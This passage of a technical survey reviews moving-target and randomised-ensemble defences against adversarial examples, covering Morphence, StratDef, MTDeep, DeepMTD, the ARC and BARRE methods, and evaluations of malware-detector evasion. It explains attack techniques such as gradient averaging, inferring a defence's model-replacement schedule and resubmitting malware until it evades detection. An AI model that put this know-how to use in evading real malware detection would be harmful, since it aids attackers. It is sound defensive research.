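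| Retraining data | MNIST, fast gradient sign | MNIST, SPSA | CIFAR10, fast gradient sign | CIFAR10, SPSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same images for all students | 88% | 52% | 95% | 84% |
| Different shifts and rotations | 80% | 40% | 86% | 78% |

These figures are direct evidence that models retrained from a shared base remain similar. Giving each student different versions of the images reduced transfer by 6 to 12 points. Adding more noise to the weights generally reduced it further, but retraining could not repair a student whose weights had too much noise. Mixing training methods also reduced transfer. In pools of four students, transfer was lowest when two (on MNIST) or three (on CIFAR10) were adversarially trained, and it rose again when all four were.

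### Morphence 2.0: sorting images before answering

Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) found in *Morphence-2.0* that confidence was a poor way to choose between students. On CIFAR10, Morphence sent 91% of normal images to ordinary students, as intended, but it also sent those students 58% of the images altered by the fast gradient sign method and nearly all those altered by PGD. The ordinary students were evidently confident even when an attack had fooled them.

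Version 2.0 adds a detector for out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those in the training data. A separate network turns each image into a list of features, and the detector measures how far that list is from those of the training images. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies, so a deviation of 1 in a feature that typically varies by 0.2 counts for more than a deviation of 3 in a feature that typically varies by 3.

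If the distance is above a threshold, the most confident adversarially trained student answers, and otherwise the most confident ordinary student does. The designers set the threshold from normal images. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of normal images count as suspicious, and at the 90th about 10% do. These are the accuracies on CIFAR10:

| Attack | Morphence | Version 2.0, 95th percentile | Version 2.0, 90th percentile |
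| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.7% | 83.3% | 79.4% |
| Fast gradient sign | 38.8% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD | 10.3% | 28.2% | 52.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 40.9% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| SPSA | 62.8% | 70.1% | 75.1% |

The PGD results closely track how well the detector recognises PGD images. At the 95th percentile it recognised 44% of them, and at the 90th it recognised all of them but lowered accuracy on normal images by about four points. On MNIST the detector separated normal images from PGD images perfectly, and accuracy under PGD rose from 58.0% to 94.1%.

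The researchers again built the fast gradient sign, PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples on the base model, without accounting for the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for a perturbation that keeps the distance below the threshold. Nine of the ten students are adversarially trained, so any image that passes as normal on CIFAR10 goes to the one ordinary student, and such an attacker would have to fool only that undefended network.

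The CIFAR10 tests also allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, nearly ten times the limit of 8 brightness levels used in many other studies. Direct PGD with such a high limit should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero, but the undefended base model's accuracy was still 10.1%. The attack may have been poorly tuned, which would make all the PGD figures too favourable. Large perturbations are also easier to detect, so the 90th-percentile results might not hold for smaller ones.

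### StratDef: different kinds of malware detector

*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) applies a moving-target defence to *DREBIN*-style malware detection for Android and Windows programs. In this kind of detection, the classifier's input is a list of ones and zeros that record whether a program has each of many features, such as a call to a particular system function. Most image attacks need changes before they apply to this task, because an attacker can't change these features by small fractions.

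In StratDef, the defender chooses the models before deployment, starting with a large set of candidates. These can include decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, as well as versions that already have a defence, such as networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The defender then selects a pool, considering accuracy, robustness and how easily attacks transfer between its members.

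When a program arrives, StratDef chooses one model from the pool to classify it. Rashid and Such tried three ways of setting each model's probability of being chosen: equal probabilities, a Bayesian Stackelberg game like MTDeep's, and a rule of thumb based on how the models performed. The defender can adapt the pool and the probabilities to information about likely attackers. Without such information, StratDef assumes the strongest attacker and the heaviest attack.

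Mixing model types is better justified here than for photographs, because random forests resisted transferred attacks in Demontis and colleagues' Android tests. Rashid and Such also criticise earlier moving-target defences for using small pools made up mainly of neural networks that differ only in their training.

In most of the StratDef tests, the attacker had the classifiers' training data and knew which features they used, but did not know which models were in the pool or how StratDef chose among them. This attacker trained surrogates and relied on transfer. Another attacker knew nothing in advance and trained a surrogate on StratDef's outputs, and a third used only universal perturbations.

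Rashid and Such report that StratDef can raise accuracy by more than 50% in the worst conditions on both Android and Windows. Of the existing defences they compared, only a few adversarially trained models were much better than ordinary ones, and StratDef outperformed those. By Kerckhoffs's principle, however, the defence should not rely on keeping its list of models secret, and an attacker who knew the list could build examples against the whole pool. Rashid and Such also only partly checked whether altered programs would still work, because they changed the list of features rather than the program itself.

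### Timing, secrecy, diversity and cost

| System | What changes, and when | What the attacker lacks | Source of diversity | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTDeep | The network that answers, with every image | The current draw | Different architectures | One network per image, no retraining |
| fMTD and DeepMTD | The forks, after updates or when the device is idle | The forks' weights | Noise and retraining | 3 to 20 networks per image, 45 minutes for 20 forks |
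| Morphence | The whole pool, after a set number of queries | The students' weights | Noise, altered training images, some adversarial training | Ten networks per image, constant training |
| Morphence 2.0 | As for Morphence | The students' weights | As for Morphence | A detector, then one to nine networks per image |
| StratDef | The model that answers, with every program | The current draw, and in the tests also the list of models | Different kinds of model and existing defences | One model per program, a large set to train in advance |

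The overhead figures for Morphence come from the CIFAR10 tests with ten students. Version 2.0 could run only the group of students that the detector selects, but the others still take up memory and training time.

MTDeep and StratDef can change their answer from one query to the next with almost no overhead, but their models stay the same, so an attacker has unlimited time to study them. Morphence and fMTD limit that time by replacing their models, which requires more training. To reduce that training, they start every model from the same base, which makes the models more alike. Song and colleagues' tests show the effect most clearly, because networks trained from scratch withstood attacks better than those forked from a shared base, even when the attacker had copied the defender's workflow.

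Most of the designers gave the attacker some inside knowledge, but few let the attacker use it against the complete defence:

| Test | What the attacker knew | What the attacker did with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MTDeep | All the networks and their probabilities | Chose among attacks built on one network each |
| fMTD, 2019 | The factory model | Attacked the factory model alone |
| DeepMTD, 2021 | The factory model, the training data and the workflow | Attacked 20 home-made forks together |
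| Morphence and version 2.0 | The base model, or only the system's answers | Attacked the base model, or searched through queries |
| Morphence, copied model | Only the system's answers | Attacked a surrogate trained on those answers |
| StratDef | The training data and features, or only the system's answers | Attacked surrogates |

Only the 2021 DeepMTD test included an attacker who built each example against many models made the same way as the defender's. The query attacks on Morphence were run against the complete system, but they used SPSA, a general method that does not exploit the confidence rule or the detector.

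## Attacks by someone who knows the model pool

When a randomised ensemble answers a query, the only secret is which model the defender has drawn. An attacker who has all the models, and knows the probability $q_i$ of drawing each one, can't predict the draw but can look for the perturbation that does best on average over all possible draws. The goal is to maximise the chance of an error, but a gradient attack can't climb this probability directly, because it changes only where some model's label flips and is flat everywhere else. Attackers usually maximise the average loss instead:

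$$\bar L(\delta)=\sum_i q_i\,L_i(x+\delta,y).$$

The gradient of $\bar L$ is the weighted average of the models' own gradients, so PGD can use it as it would a single network's gradient. Each step against a pool of five models takes five gradient computations and no queries to the deployed system. Pinot and colleagues tested their randomised pair with this attack, which many papers call adaptive PGD.

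Other defences add random noise to the image or shift it at random, so there are too many possible draws to list. The attacker can instead sample some draws and average their gradients, a method called expectation over transformation. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss by 0.2 on average, and the estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, and the average of 100 draws gives it 98% of the time.

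According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many published defences had seemed robust only because they made the gradients useless to standard attacks. Randomness was one cause of this. The three researchers adapted their attacks to each cause and defeated most of the defences proposed at the time.

### Fixing the randomness, then restoring it

An evaluator should therefore test a randomised defence in two stages. In the first, the evaluator fixes the draw so that the same model handles every query, then attacks that model with full access. Repeating this for every model in the pool shows how robust each one is on its own. If the attack can't fool a fixed model even with a very large budget, the attack is probably flawed.

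In the second stage, the evaluator restores the random draw and attacks the whole pool. The difference between the two results is the protection from the hidden draw. If every model keeps 40% accuracy when fixed and the ensemble keeps 46%, the draw adds six percentage points.

The first stage also helps check the second. For example, a defence that picks one of five fully vulnerable models with equal probability can't be more than 80% accurate under attack. If its measured accuracy under the attack on the whole pool is 90%, that attack has missed adversarial examples that the evaluator already has from the first stage.

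### When the average misleads

The averaged attack can fail even when every model in the pool is easy to fool. In a two-dimensional example, an image lies at the origin and two linear classifiers each answer half the time. Model 1 misclassifies the image once the attacker moves it more than 0.9 to the right, and model 2 does so once the attacker moves it more than 0.9 upwards. The attacker can move the image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.

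Moving the image 1 unit to the right fools model 1, so the ensemble is wrong half the time. But model 1's gradient points right and model 2's points up, so their average points along the diagonal. A full step in that direction moves the image 0.71 units right and 0.71 units up, which fools neither model. The evaluator therefore records 100% accuracy on this image, when the correct figure is 50%.

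The diagonal step would be the best attack on a classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the diagonal, but the pool doesn't contain such a classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for two-class linear models in general, every step of the averaged attack is the same as a PGD step against an auxiliary classifier. This classifier's weights are a mixture of the real models' weights, and it may not be in the pool.

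Searching harder doesn't solve the problem, because nearly fooling both models can raise the average loss more than fooling one. If both models have weight vectors of length 1 and use the standard logistic loss, the average loss is 0.60 at the diagonal point, which fools neither model, and 0.54 at the point that fools model 1. With much steeper scores, the point that fools model 1 would have the higher average loss, but a search that started from the original image would still begin by moving along the diagonal.

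The proof that the averaged attack can miss an existing adversarial example uses a more extreme case, in which the two models have opposite weights. Suppose the image is at 0 on a number line, model 1 is wrong below −1, model 2 is wrong above +1, and the attack can move the image by up to 2. The two gradients cancel at 0, so the attack never moves the image, although moving it by 2 in either direction would fool one of the models. A random starting point would fix this case, because the model with the nearer boundary would have the larger gradient. It would not help in the diagonal case, where the search would return to the diagonal from any starting point.

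The more the gradients differ, the more images the averaged attack can miss. If two models' gradients are 120 degrees apart, a step halfway between them makes only half as much progress towards each boundary as a direct step. The attack then fails on images whose boundaries lie between half the budget and the full budget away. Pools trained to have dissimilar gradients therefore tend to look more robust under this test than they are.

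*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already warned that an attack on the average may be "arbitrarily ineffective". It proposed finding the perturbation that minimises the highest accuracy among the models. This suits an attacker who must be ready for any model in the pool, but it is a different goal from maximising the average chance of an error.

Finding the best attack on a large pool is also hard in principle. Meunier and colleagues explain why for an equally weighted mixture of linear classifiers. The attacker wants a perturbation that puts the input on the wrong side of as many boundaries as possible. This is equivalent to fitting a linear classifier to a set of points with as few mistakes as possible. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the number of points grows.

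The difficulty comes from the size of the pool, so it does little to protect a small one. Five linear models form only 31 possible groups, and finding the shortest perturbation that fools every model in a group is a routine calculation. For neural networks, this calculation cannot be done exactly in practice, even for one model.

### ARC: one model at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), that never averages the gradients. For two-class linear models it works as follows:

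1. Start with no perturbation and take the models in order, beginning with the one that answers most often.
2. Find the shortest route from the image to that model's decision boundary.
3. Add a step along this route to the current perturbation, then rescale the total to the full budget. If the boundary is within reach, make the step large enough that the model is still fooled after the rescaling.
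4. Keep the new perturbation unless it makes the ensemble more accurate, and go on to the next model.

In the diagonal example, ARC first moves the image one unit to the right, which fools model 1. To fool model 2 as well, it tries changing the direction of the move to almost straight up, but then the image no longer fools model 1. The ensemble is wrong half the time either way, so ARC reports the correct error rate of 50%.

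For linear models, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists and every model classifies the original image correctly. They don't claim that it finds the best one, and a small change to the two-model example shows that it may not. If both boundaries are 0.6 away, ARC's second candidate moves the image about 0.54 to the right and 0.84 upwards, which fools only model 2, while the diagonal step would now fool both models. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and keep the more damaging result for each image.

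For neural networks, ARC repeatedly treats each model as linear near the current image and takes a limited step towards the nearest wrong label. It estimates the distance to each wrong label by dividing the gap between that label's score and the correct label's score by the size of the gap's gradient. Suppose the correct label is "dog". If "cat" trails by 2 points and the gradient has size 10, the estimated distance to "cat" is 0.2. If "fox" trails by only 1 point but the gradient has size 2, the estimated distance to "fox" is 0.5, so ARC steps towards "cat".

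These estimates are slow to compute when there are many labels. On CIFAR-100, considering all 99 wrong labels took 50 minutes for the full test set, while considering only the four with the highest scores took less than four minutes. The measured accuracy differed by about 0.1 points.

### The randomised pair under ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained pairs of models using Pinot and colleagues' method. They adversarially trained one model, then trained a second on adversarial examples made against the first. They set the probability of drawing each model to get the best results under the averaged attack, which meant using the first model about 90% of the time. The table shows robust accuracy with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on a 0–1 scale, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

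| Dataset and network | First model alone, PGD | First model alone, ARC | Pair, averaged attack | Pair, ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

On CIFAR10, the pair seemed 15 points more robust than the single model under the averaged attack, but ARC removed the whole gain. On four other architectures, ARC lowered the pair's accuracy by 14 to 15 points. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that such pairs are more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained model, but they compare ARC's result for the pair with PGD's result for the single model, which makes the pair look worse than it is. When ARC is used against both, the pair is only 1.65 points less accurate than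 the single model on CIFAR10.

Fixing the draw would have exposed the error without ARC. Replaying examples made for each model alone, as in the earlier calculation for Pinot's original pair, limits this pair's accuracy on CIFAR10 to about 46.5%. The accuracy measured under the averaged attack was 61.10%. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, attacking the first model alone reduced accuracy more than the averaged attack did whenever that model answered at least 80% of queries.

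The same calculation shows that ARC can miss examples too. On SVHN, the pair's accuracy under ARC was 52.01%, which made it seem 3 points more robust than its first model, but replaying the single-model examples limits the pair's accuracy to about 49.2%.

Running the averaged attack from ten random starting points and keeping the highest loss made the pair look slightly stronger on CIFAR10, at 62.95%. The diagonal example would suggest this result, since a higher average loss need not mean more errors. Under ARC, the pair did best when the first model answered every query, which is consistent with the theorem on mixing two models.

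Averaging can still work if the attacker averages the probabilities that the models assign to each label, instead of the losses. Dbouk and Shanbhag later reported that Zhang and colleagues had independently broken Pinot's defence this way in 2022.

### DVERGE models under a joint attack

Yang and colleagues used DVERGE to train models that rely on different fragile features. These models are a harder test for ARC because adversarial examples made on one rarely fool another. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three published DVERGE ResNet-20s and chose among them at random with equal probability. Each model kept about 87% accuracy on examples built with PGD on either of the others, but had 0% accuracy on examples built on itself.

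If an attacker works on one model at a time, the ensemble is therefore about (0 + 87 + 87)/3 = 58% accurate. With a budget of 8/255, the averaged attack reduced accuracy to 43.36%, about the same as that of a single adversarially trained network. ARC reduced it to 14.88%, so each altered image fooled an average of 2.55 of the three models.

ARC was also stronger than the averaged attack against ensembles trained with ADP and TRS, and the difference was again large for TRS.

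### Pools in which every model is robust

The results are better when every model in the pool is somewhat robust on its own. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag followed their attack with BARRE, a boosting algorithm that trains a pool by adding models one at a time.

The first BARRE model is an ordinary adversarially trained network. Each new model starts as a copy of the previous one and is trained on adversarial examples made against the whole pool, including the new model. Pinot's method leaves the new model out of the attack, so that model has no defence against examples made for it. BARRE makes its training examples with the averaged attack because pools trained with ARC did well on the training images but worse on new ones.

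The method also adjusts the probability of drawing each model. It attacks the pool, counts how often each model fails, moves probability away from the models that fail most, and repeats. This approaches the best probabilities if the attack is perfect, but no practical attack on neural networks is perfect. With three models, there are only ten sets of probabilities to check. In these, the defender uses one model alone, divides the queries equally between two or among all three, or gives one model half of the queries and the others a quarter each.

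Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with pools of networks adversarially trained independently from different random starting weights. They also drew at random from pools trained with MRBoost, a method designed for ensembles that average their outputs. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR10 under ARC at 8/255 for pools of four ResNet-18s or five of either smaller network.

| Network | One adversarially trained model | Independent models | MRBoost | BARRE |
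| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |

Independent adversarial training, which does nothing to make the models differ, achieved 71% to 91% of BARRE's gain. BARRE also raised accuracy on unaltered images, from 73.2% to 76.3% with ResNet-20 and from 81.0% to 83.5% with ResNet-18.

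Under ARC, the five ResNet-20s in the BARRE pool averaged 39.8% accuracy individually, and the five trained independently averaged 42.1%. Since the defender drew each model in a pool with equal probability, these averages are the accuracy that would remain if the attacker knew every draw. Hiding the draw therefore added about 7.5 points for BARRE and 3.7 for the independent models. But if attackers can discover which model is in service, or if one model stays in service for a long time, the independently trained pool is the better choice.

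The averaged attack was also much less misleading here. Against the BARRE ResNet-20s it gave 49.8%, about 2.4 points above ARC's figure. The gap was 3.5 points for the independent ResNet-20s and 28 points for the DVERGE pool. This fits the finding that adversarially trained networks tend to share vulnerabilities, since a step along the average of similar gradients harms all the models.

Some of BARRE's measured gain could still come from adversarial examples that the attack missed, because searching for them is harder against five networks together than against one. The table uses an improved version of ARC that takes the models in random order, which lowered BARRE's ResNet-20 result from 48.05% to 47.35%. In earlier tests with the Euclidean norm, a pool of eight independently trained ResNet-20s gained less than 3 points over a single network.

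The clearest practical benefit of drawing one model per query is reduced computation. With four ResNet-18s, averaging the outputs of an MRBoost ensemble gave 52.15% robust accuracy, while drawing one BARRE model per query gave 52.13% with a quarter of the computation. Drawing from five BARRE ResNet-20s was also slightly more robust than always using one adversarially trained MobileNetV1, and took about a quarter as many operations per query. The defender still has to train and store every model in the pool.

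### Simulated contests

These tests give the attacker every model's gradient at every step. *Ares*, a framework by Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), simulates a more limited attacker, who receives gradients only from the model that answers. In each round, the attacker submits an image, the defender draws a model to classify it, and the attacker uses that model's gradient to take one PGD step. The attacker has 20 rounds and wins as soon as any answer is wrong.

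The researchers used CIFAR10 and a budget of 8/255. Their pools combined ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG11 networks, with and without adversarial training, and they ran 100 contests for each pool. These are the average numbers of rounds before the attacker won:

| Models in the pool | Rounds |
| --- | --- |
| One ordinary ResNet-18 | 2.28 |
| Three ordinary models, one of each architecture | 4.64 |
| One adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 8.44 |
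| That model and an ordinary ResNet-18 | 5.66 |
| Three adversarially trained models, one of each architecture | 9.72 |

Drawing from three ordinary networks raised the average time to failure only from about two rounds to about five. With adversarial training, the two averages differ by little more than one round, and their confidence intervals overlap. Adding an ordinary model to an adversarially trained one made the defence fail sooner, usually because the ordinary model gave the wrong answer.

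Ahmed and colleagues' accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with their statement that the attacker always won. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 82.6% of unaltered images correctly and 51.6% after ten PGD steps at the same budget. It therefore still classified about 62% of the images it first got right, and ten more steps would probably not have fooled it on all of them. The averages cover only successful attacks, so they measure how quickly the attacker won, not how often the defence held.

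The researchers attribute the failure of moving-target defences to the models' loss gradients pointing in similar directions. If following one model's gradient also raises the loss of the others, the attacker makes progress whichever model is in use. To test this, they compared the loss gradients of a ResNet-18 and a VGG11 and found average cosine similarities between 0.84 and 0.96 over the rounds of a contest, even when only one of the two had adversarial training.

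This explanation agrees with the first-order account of transfer, but the evidence for it is weak. Each similarity figure comes from a single image, and the paper describes the measurement once as a comparison of gradients and elsewhere as a comparison of perturbations. The figures are also surprisingly high, given that *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found almost no similarity between where ordinary classifiers and adversarially trained ones are sensitive to attack.

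Ahmed and colleagues suggest training the pool to have more diverse gradients, with methods such as TRS. That should slow the attacker in their Ares simulation, whose successive steps roughly follow the average gradient. It might not stop ARC, which did far more damage to a TRS ensemble than the averaged attack did. A pool could therefore last many rounds in Ares even if an attacker who has all its models could fool it easily.

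Designers of more recent defences don't always consider such an attacker. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for tasks such as fraud detection, in which each classifier uses only some of the input's features. For each query, the system draws several of these classifiers at random. It chooses the features using a score that rises with a feature's importance to an existing model and falls with that model's sensitivity to small random changes in the feature.

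Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the system's labels and tries to evade it with as few queries as possible, so they measure robustness by the number of queries an attack needs. An attacker who knew which features each classifier used could instead look for a change that misleads most of the possible draws before sending any query.

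## Attacks through queries and substitute models

An attacker outside the defender's organisation usually has no copy of the model pool and has to rely on queries, surrogate models or both. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested how well DeepMTD, Morphence, MTDeep and StratDef protected malware detectors from such attackers. Most of the defences in the study did no better than a single adversarially trained network.

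### Two attackers and three datasets

The tests used two collections of Android apps, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. The attacker starts from one of about 230 malicious programs per dataset and tries to get the defence to label it benign. The attacker may change only certain features, so that the program should still work. On the Android data, the attacker can add some features and remove others, but on SLEIPNIR it can only add them, which leaves fewer ways to evade the detector.

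Rashid and Such compared two attackers, neither of whom knows that the target is a moving-target defence. The label-only attacker sees only the target's answers, "benign" or "malicious", and has a rough idea of the features this kind of detector uses. The informed attacker also has the defence's training data.

In the transfer attack, the label-only attacker trains surrogate models on the labels the defence returns for up to about 1,500 programs, while the informed attacker trains them on the real training data. The surrogates are a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine. The attacker submits an altered program only if it fools at least three of the four, because it is then more likely to fool whichever model the defender is using.

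The query attack needs no surrogates. The attacker adds features from benign programs to the malicious program and requests a label after each change. The label-only attacker chooses the features at random, while the informed attacker starts with those most common in benign programs.

These results are for the label-only attacker. The highest rates are for the worst-performing defence, and the averages cover every defence in the study, including some that are not moving targets.

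| Attack | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer, highest evasion rate | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Queries, average evasion rate | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| Queries, highest evasion rate | 99% | 91% | 100% |

The transfer rates count only altered programs that had already fooled the surrogates, so 96.3% is not the share of all malicious programs that got through. On the Android data, the attack evaded most defences more than 65% of the time when it used different kinds of surrogate, compared with about 50% when the surrogates were all neural networks. On AndroZoo, about a hundred labelled programs were enough for it to evade nearly all the moving-target defences more than 80% of the time.

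Successful query attacks were also quick, averaging fewer than 100 queries on the Android data and fewer than 150 on SLEIPNIR against most defences. In its original evaluation, Morphence replaced its models after a budget of 1,000 queries, so an attack this short would usually finish before the first replacement.

Having the training data did not always help the attacker. The informed attacker's query attack had a higher average evasion rate on DREBIN (84.6%) and SLEIPNIR (91%) but a lower one on AndroZoo (79.6%). In the transfer attack, surrogates trained on the real data sometimes did worse than those trained on the defence's outputs. Rashid and Such suggest that the outputs better capture the defence's behaviour, and that surrogates trained on more data may overfit.

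### Defences that hardly moved

To find out whether a success could be reused, the researchers submitted each successful program 100 times. Against every defence except StratDef, the programs worked again every time. StratDef's average repeat rates were lower, with one exception:

| Attack on StratDef | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer | 95% | 53% | 65.4% |
| Queries | 100% | 53.9% | 53.5% |

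MTDeep can also vary its answers, by choosing a different network for each query, but its optimiser had selected a single network to answer them all. The optimiser may still have been working correctly. Suppose the worst attack on network A leaves it 40% accurate and every other network at most 30% accurate. Sending any queries to the others would lower accuracy under that attack, so the best strategy is to use A alone. The optimiser is therefore likely to stop randomising when attacks transfer well between the networks, and the attacker then faces one fixed model.

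DeepMTD also gave nearly constant answers. It makes new models only when the system is idle, and Rashid and Such suspect it was not replacing them effectively. In their setup, more than 60% of its 20 models had to agree before it accepted a label, so an evasive program had to fool at least 13 of them. Fooling that many was probably easier because all 20 came from the same base network. However, the test was harsh for DeepMTD, which was designed for cars and other devices where an attacker may have little chance to send queries.

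Morphence replaced its models only after a set number of queries. A hundred repeats are a tenth of a 1,000-query budget, so most of them probably went to the same pool of models as the original successful attack. The 100% repeat rate therefore doesn't show that old examples still work after the models are replaced.

### Inferring Morphence's query budget

The researchers also showed that an attacker could estimate Morphence's query budget from the labels it returned. Between replacements, the same program always gets the same label, so a different label means the pool has changed. They submitted one program thousands of times and found that its label differed between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and again between about 7,000 and 8,000.

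If the pool changes every $Q$ queries, the number of queries between any two label changes is a multiple of $Q$. The shortest gap here is about 1,000, so $Q$ is at most about 1,000. $Q$ could also be 500 or 250, because a new pool often gives the same label as the old one. Repeating the test with other programs would narrow this down. An attacker who knows $Q$ can plan to finish the attack before the next replacement, or to collect all the labels for a surrogate from one pool.

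This works best on a service with little other traffic. Other users' queries also use up the budget, so the attacker's own count no longer matches the schedule.

Rashid and Such recommend that defences change their models on a timer or at random, so that users' queries do not control the schedule. They also advise designers to assume that settings will leak, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. If a defence also varied the model from one query to the next, a changed label would no longer reveal that a model had been replaced.

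### What held up better

StratDef was the most consistent of the four. The label-only attacker's transfer attack evaded it less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo, and the query attack evaded it about 20% of the time on DREBIN. Morphence did well on SLEIPNIR, where transfer attacks by the label-only attacker succeeded about 1% of the time on average. Both systems were vulnerable to query attacks in some settings, particularly when the attacker had the training data.

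The researchers credit these results to more varied behaviour and more diverse models, and recommend building pools from several model families instead of neural networks alone. However, they designed StratDef themselves, so a comparison by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

Some of the robustness came with more false alarms. Morphence raised more than the other moving-target defences, and so did veto voting, an ordinary ensemble that labels a program malicious if any of its models does. The transfer attack never evaded veto voting on SLEIPNIR. False alarms matter more in practice than they do on the balanced test data. If 100 of 10,000 submitted programs are malicious and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones, it raises 495 false alarms.

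The attacks changed lists of features without rebuilding the programs. The rules on permitted changes make an altered program more likely to still run but do not guarantee it. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023), a related paper, cites earlier work in which just over 60% of programs altered in this way behaved as expected in a test environment. The evasion rates may therefore overstate how much working malware would evade detection.

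The results also can't be applied directly to images. Adding one feature changes a value from 0 to 1, a much larger step than a small change to a pixel, so attacks on malware detectors tend to need fewer queries. A moving-target defence for images also has to compete with single hardened models, which can already resist many black-box attacks. In *RobustBlack* (2024), nine black-box attacks succeeded between 9% and nearly 100% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50 but at most 3.6% of the time against a robust one. An attacker with a robust surrogate might do better, as Awad and colleagues found.

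### Submitting the same input again

A defence that does vary its answers gives the attacker another option, which is to keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.1$, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds 88% of the time. For small $p$, the attacker needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95% chance of success. With an example that fools only one model in the pool, the attacker needs 14 attempts to reach 95% against five fully vulnerable models, each equally likely to answer, and 299 against a hundred. A larger pool therefore makes the attacker send more queries but doesn't stop the attack.

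*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compares randomised defences with fixed versions of the same defences. It calls the advantage attackers gain by trying repeatedly the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. Suppose a randomised classifier is right 90% of the time on every image. Fixing its random choices in advance might give a classifier that is always right on 90% of images and always wrong on the rest. The two are equally accurate on a first attempt. After twenty attempts, the randomised classifier has been right every time on only 12% of images, while the fixed one is still right on 90%.

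Lucas and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to several copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. They compared it with a fixed version that used the same noise patterns for every query. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR10 test image and calculated how often each defence would fail as the number of attempts rose. The randomised version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's in every setting they tried, including the one with 100 copies per answer, which the method's designers had used. The images apparently carried no adversarial perturbation, so the errors came from the defence's own noise. An attacker who first moved an image towards the decision boundary would presumably need fewer attempts.

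### When repeated attempts are not independent

The formula assumes a fresh random draw for each attempt, but a fixed model gives the same answer every time it receives the same example. If 10% of an attacker's examples fool a fixed model, still only 10% will have fooled it after each has been submitted twenty times. In the malware tests, DeepMTD, MTDeep and Morphence mostly behaved like fixed models, so repeating a failed example gained the attacker nothing, but a successful one kept working.

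The probability of success may also differ between examples. Suppose a tenth of them always work and the rest never do. The average probability is 0.1, but twenty attempts with each example give a success rate of only 10%, rather than the 88% the formula predicts. Putting an average probability into the formula gives an upper bound, because extra attempts help least with examples that almost always or almost never work. With StratDef's average repeat rate of 53.9% on SLEIPNIR, a program that had worked before would succeed at least once in three attempts at most about 90% of the time.

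Attempts can fail together even when the attacker changes the example each time, as they did in the deepfake-detector study.

### Whether to fix the random choice

Lucas and colleagues conclude that defences should avoid randomness where possible. To check whether removing randomness would weaken defences against an attacker with full access, they ran PGD on randomised and fixed versions of three defences. For smoothing, the two versions became about equally robust once each answer used five noisy copies of the image. The two versions were almost equally robust for a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an energy-based model, a network that scores how likely an image is.

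The result for DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, was less clear. Under attack, it kept 88% accuracy when it used fresh noise each time and 67% when it used one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three worked as well as fresh noise. The researchers take this as evidence that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning step. But an attacker who knew all three patterns could average the gradients over them, so accuracy may have risen from 67% to 88% partly because PGD is harder to run while the noise keeps changing.

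Fixed defences are also easier to evaluate. The same paper proposes testing a grid of points on a slice of one to six dimensions through the space of possible perturbations. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses in the same slice, the gradients are probably misleading. On a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, one run of PGD found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the grid found 95%. On an undefended network, one run of PGD found 92%.

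However, fixing the random choice makes it easier to search for an adversarial example through queries. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that randomness helps against query-based attacks, because inconsistent answers make it harder for the attacker to tell which changes are working. Random draws hinder an attacker who is still searching for an example but help one who already has an example that sometimes works. Randomness is therefore more attractive if the service can limit repeated submissions.

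### Watching for suspicious queries

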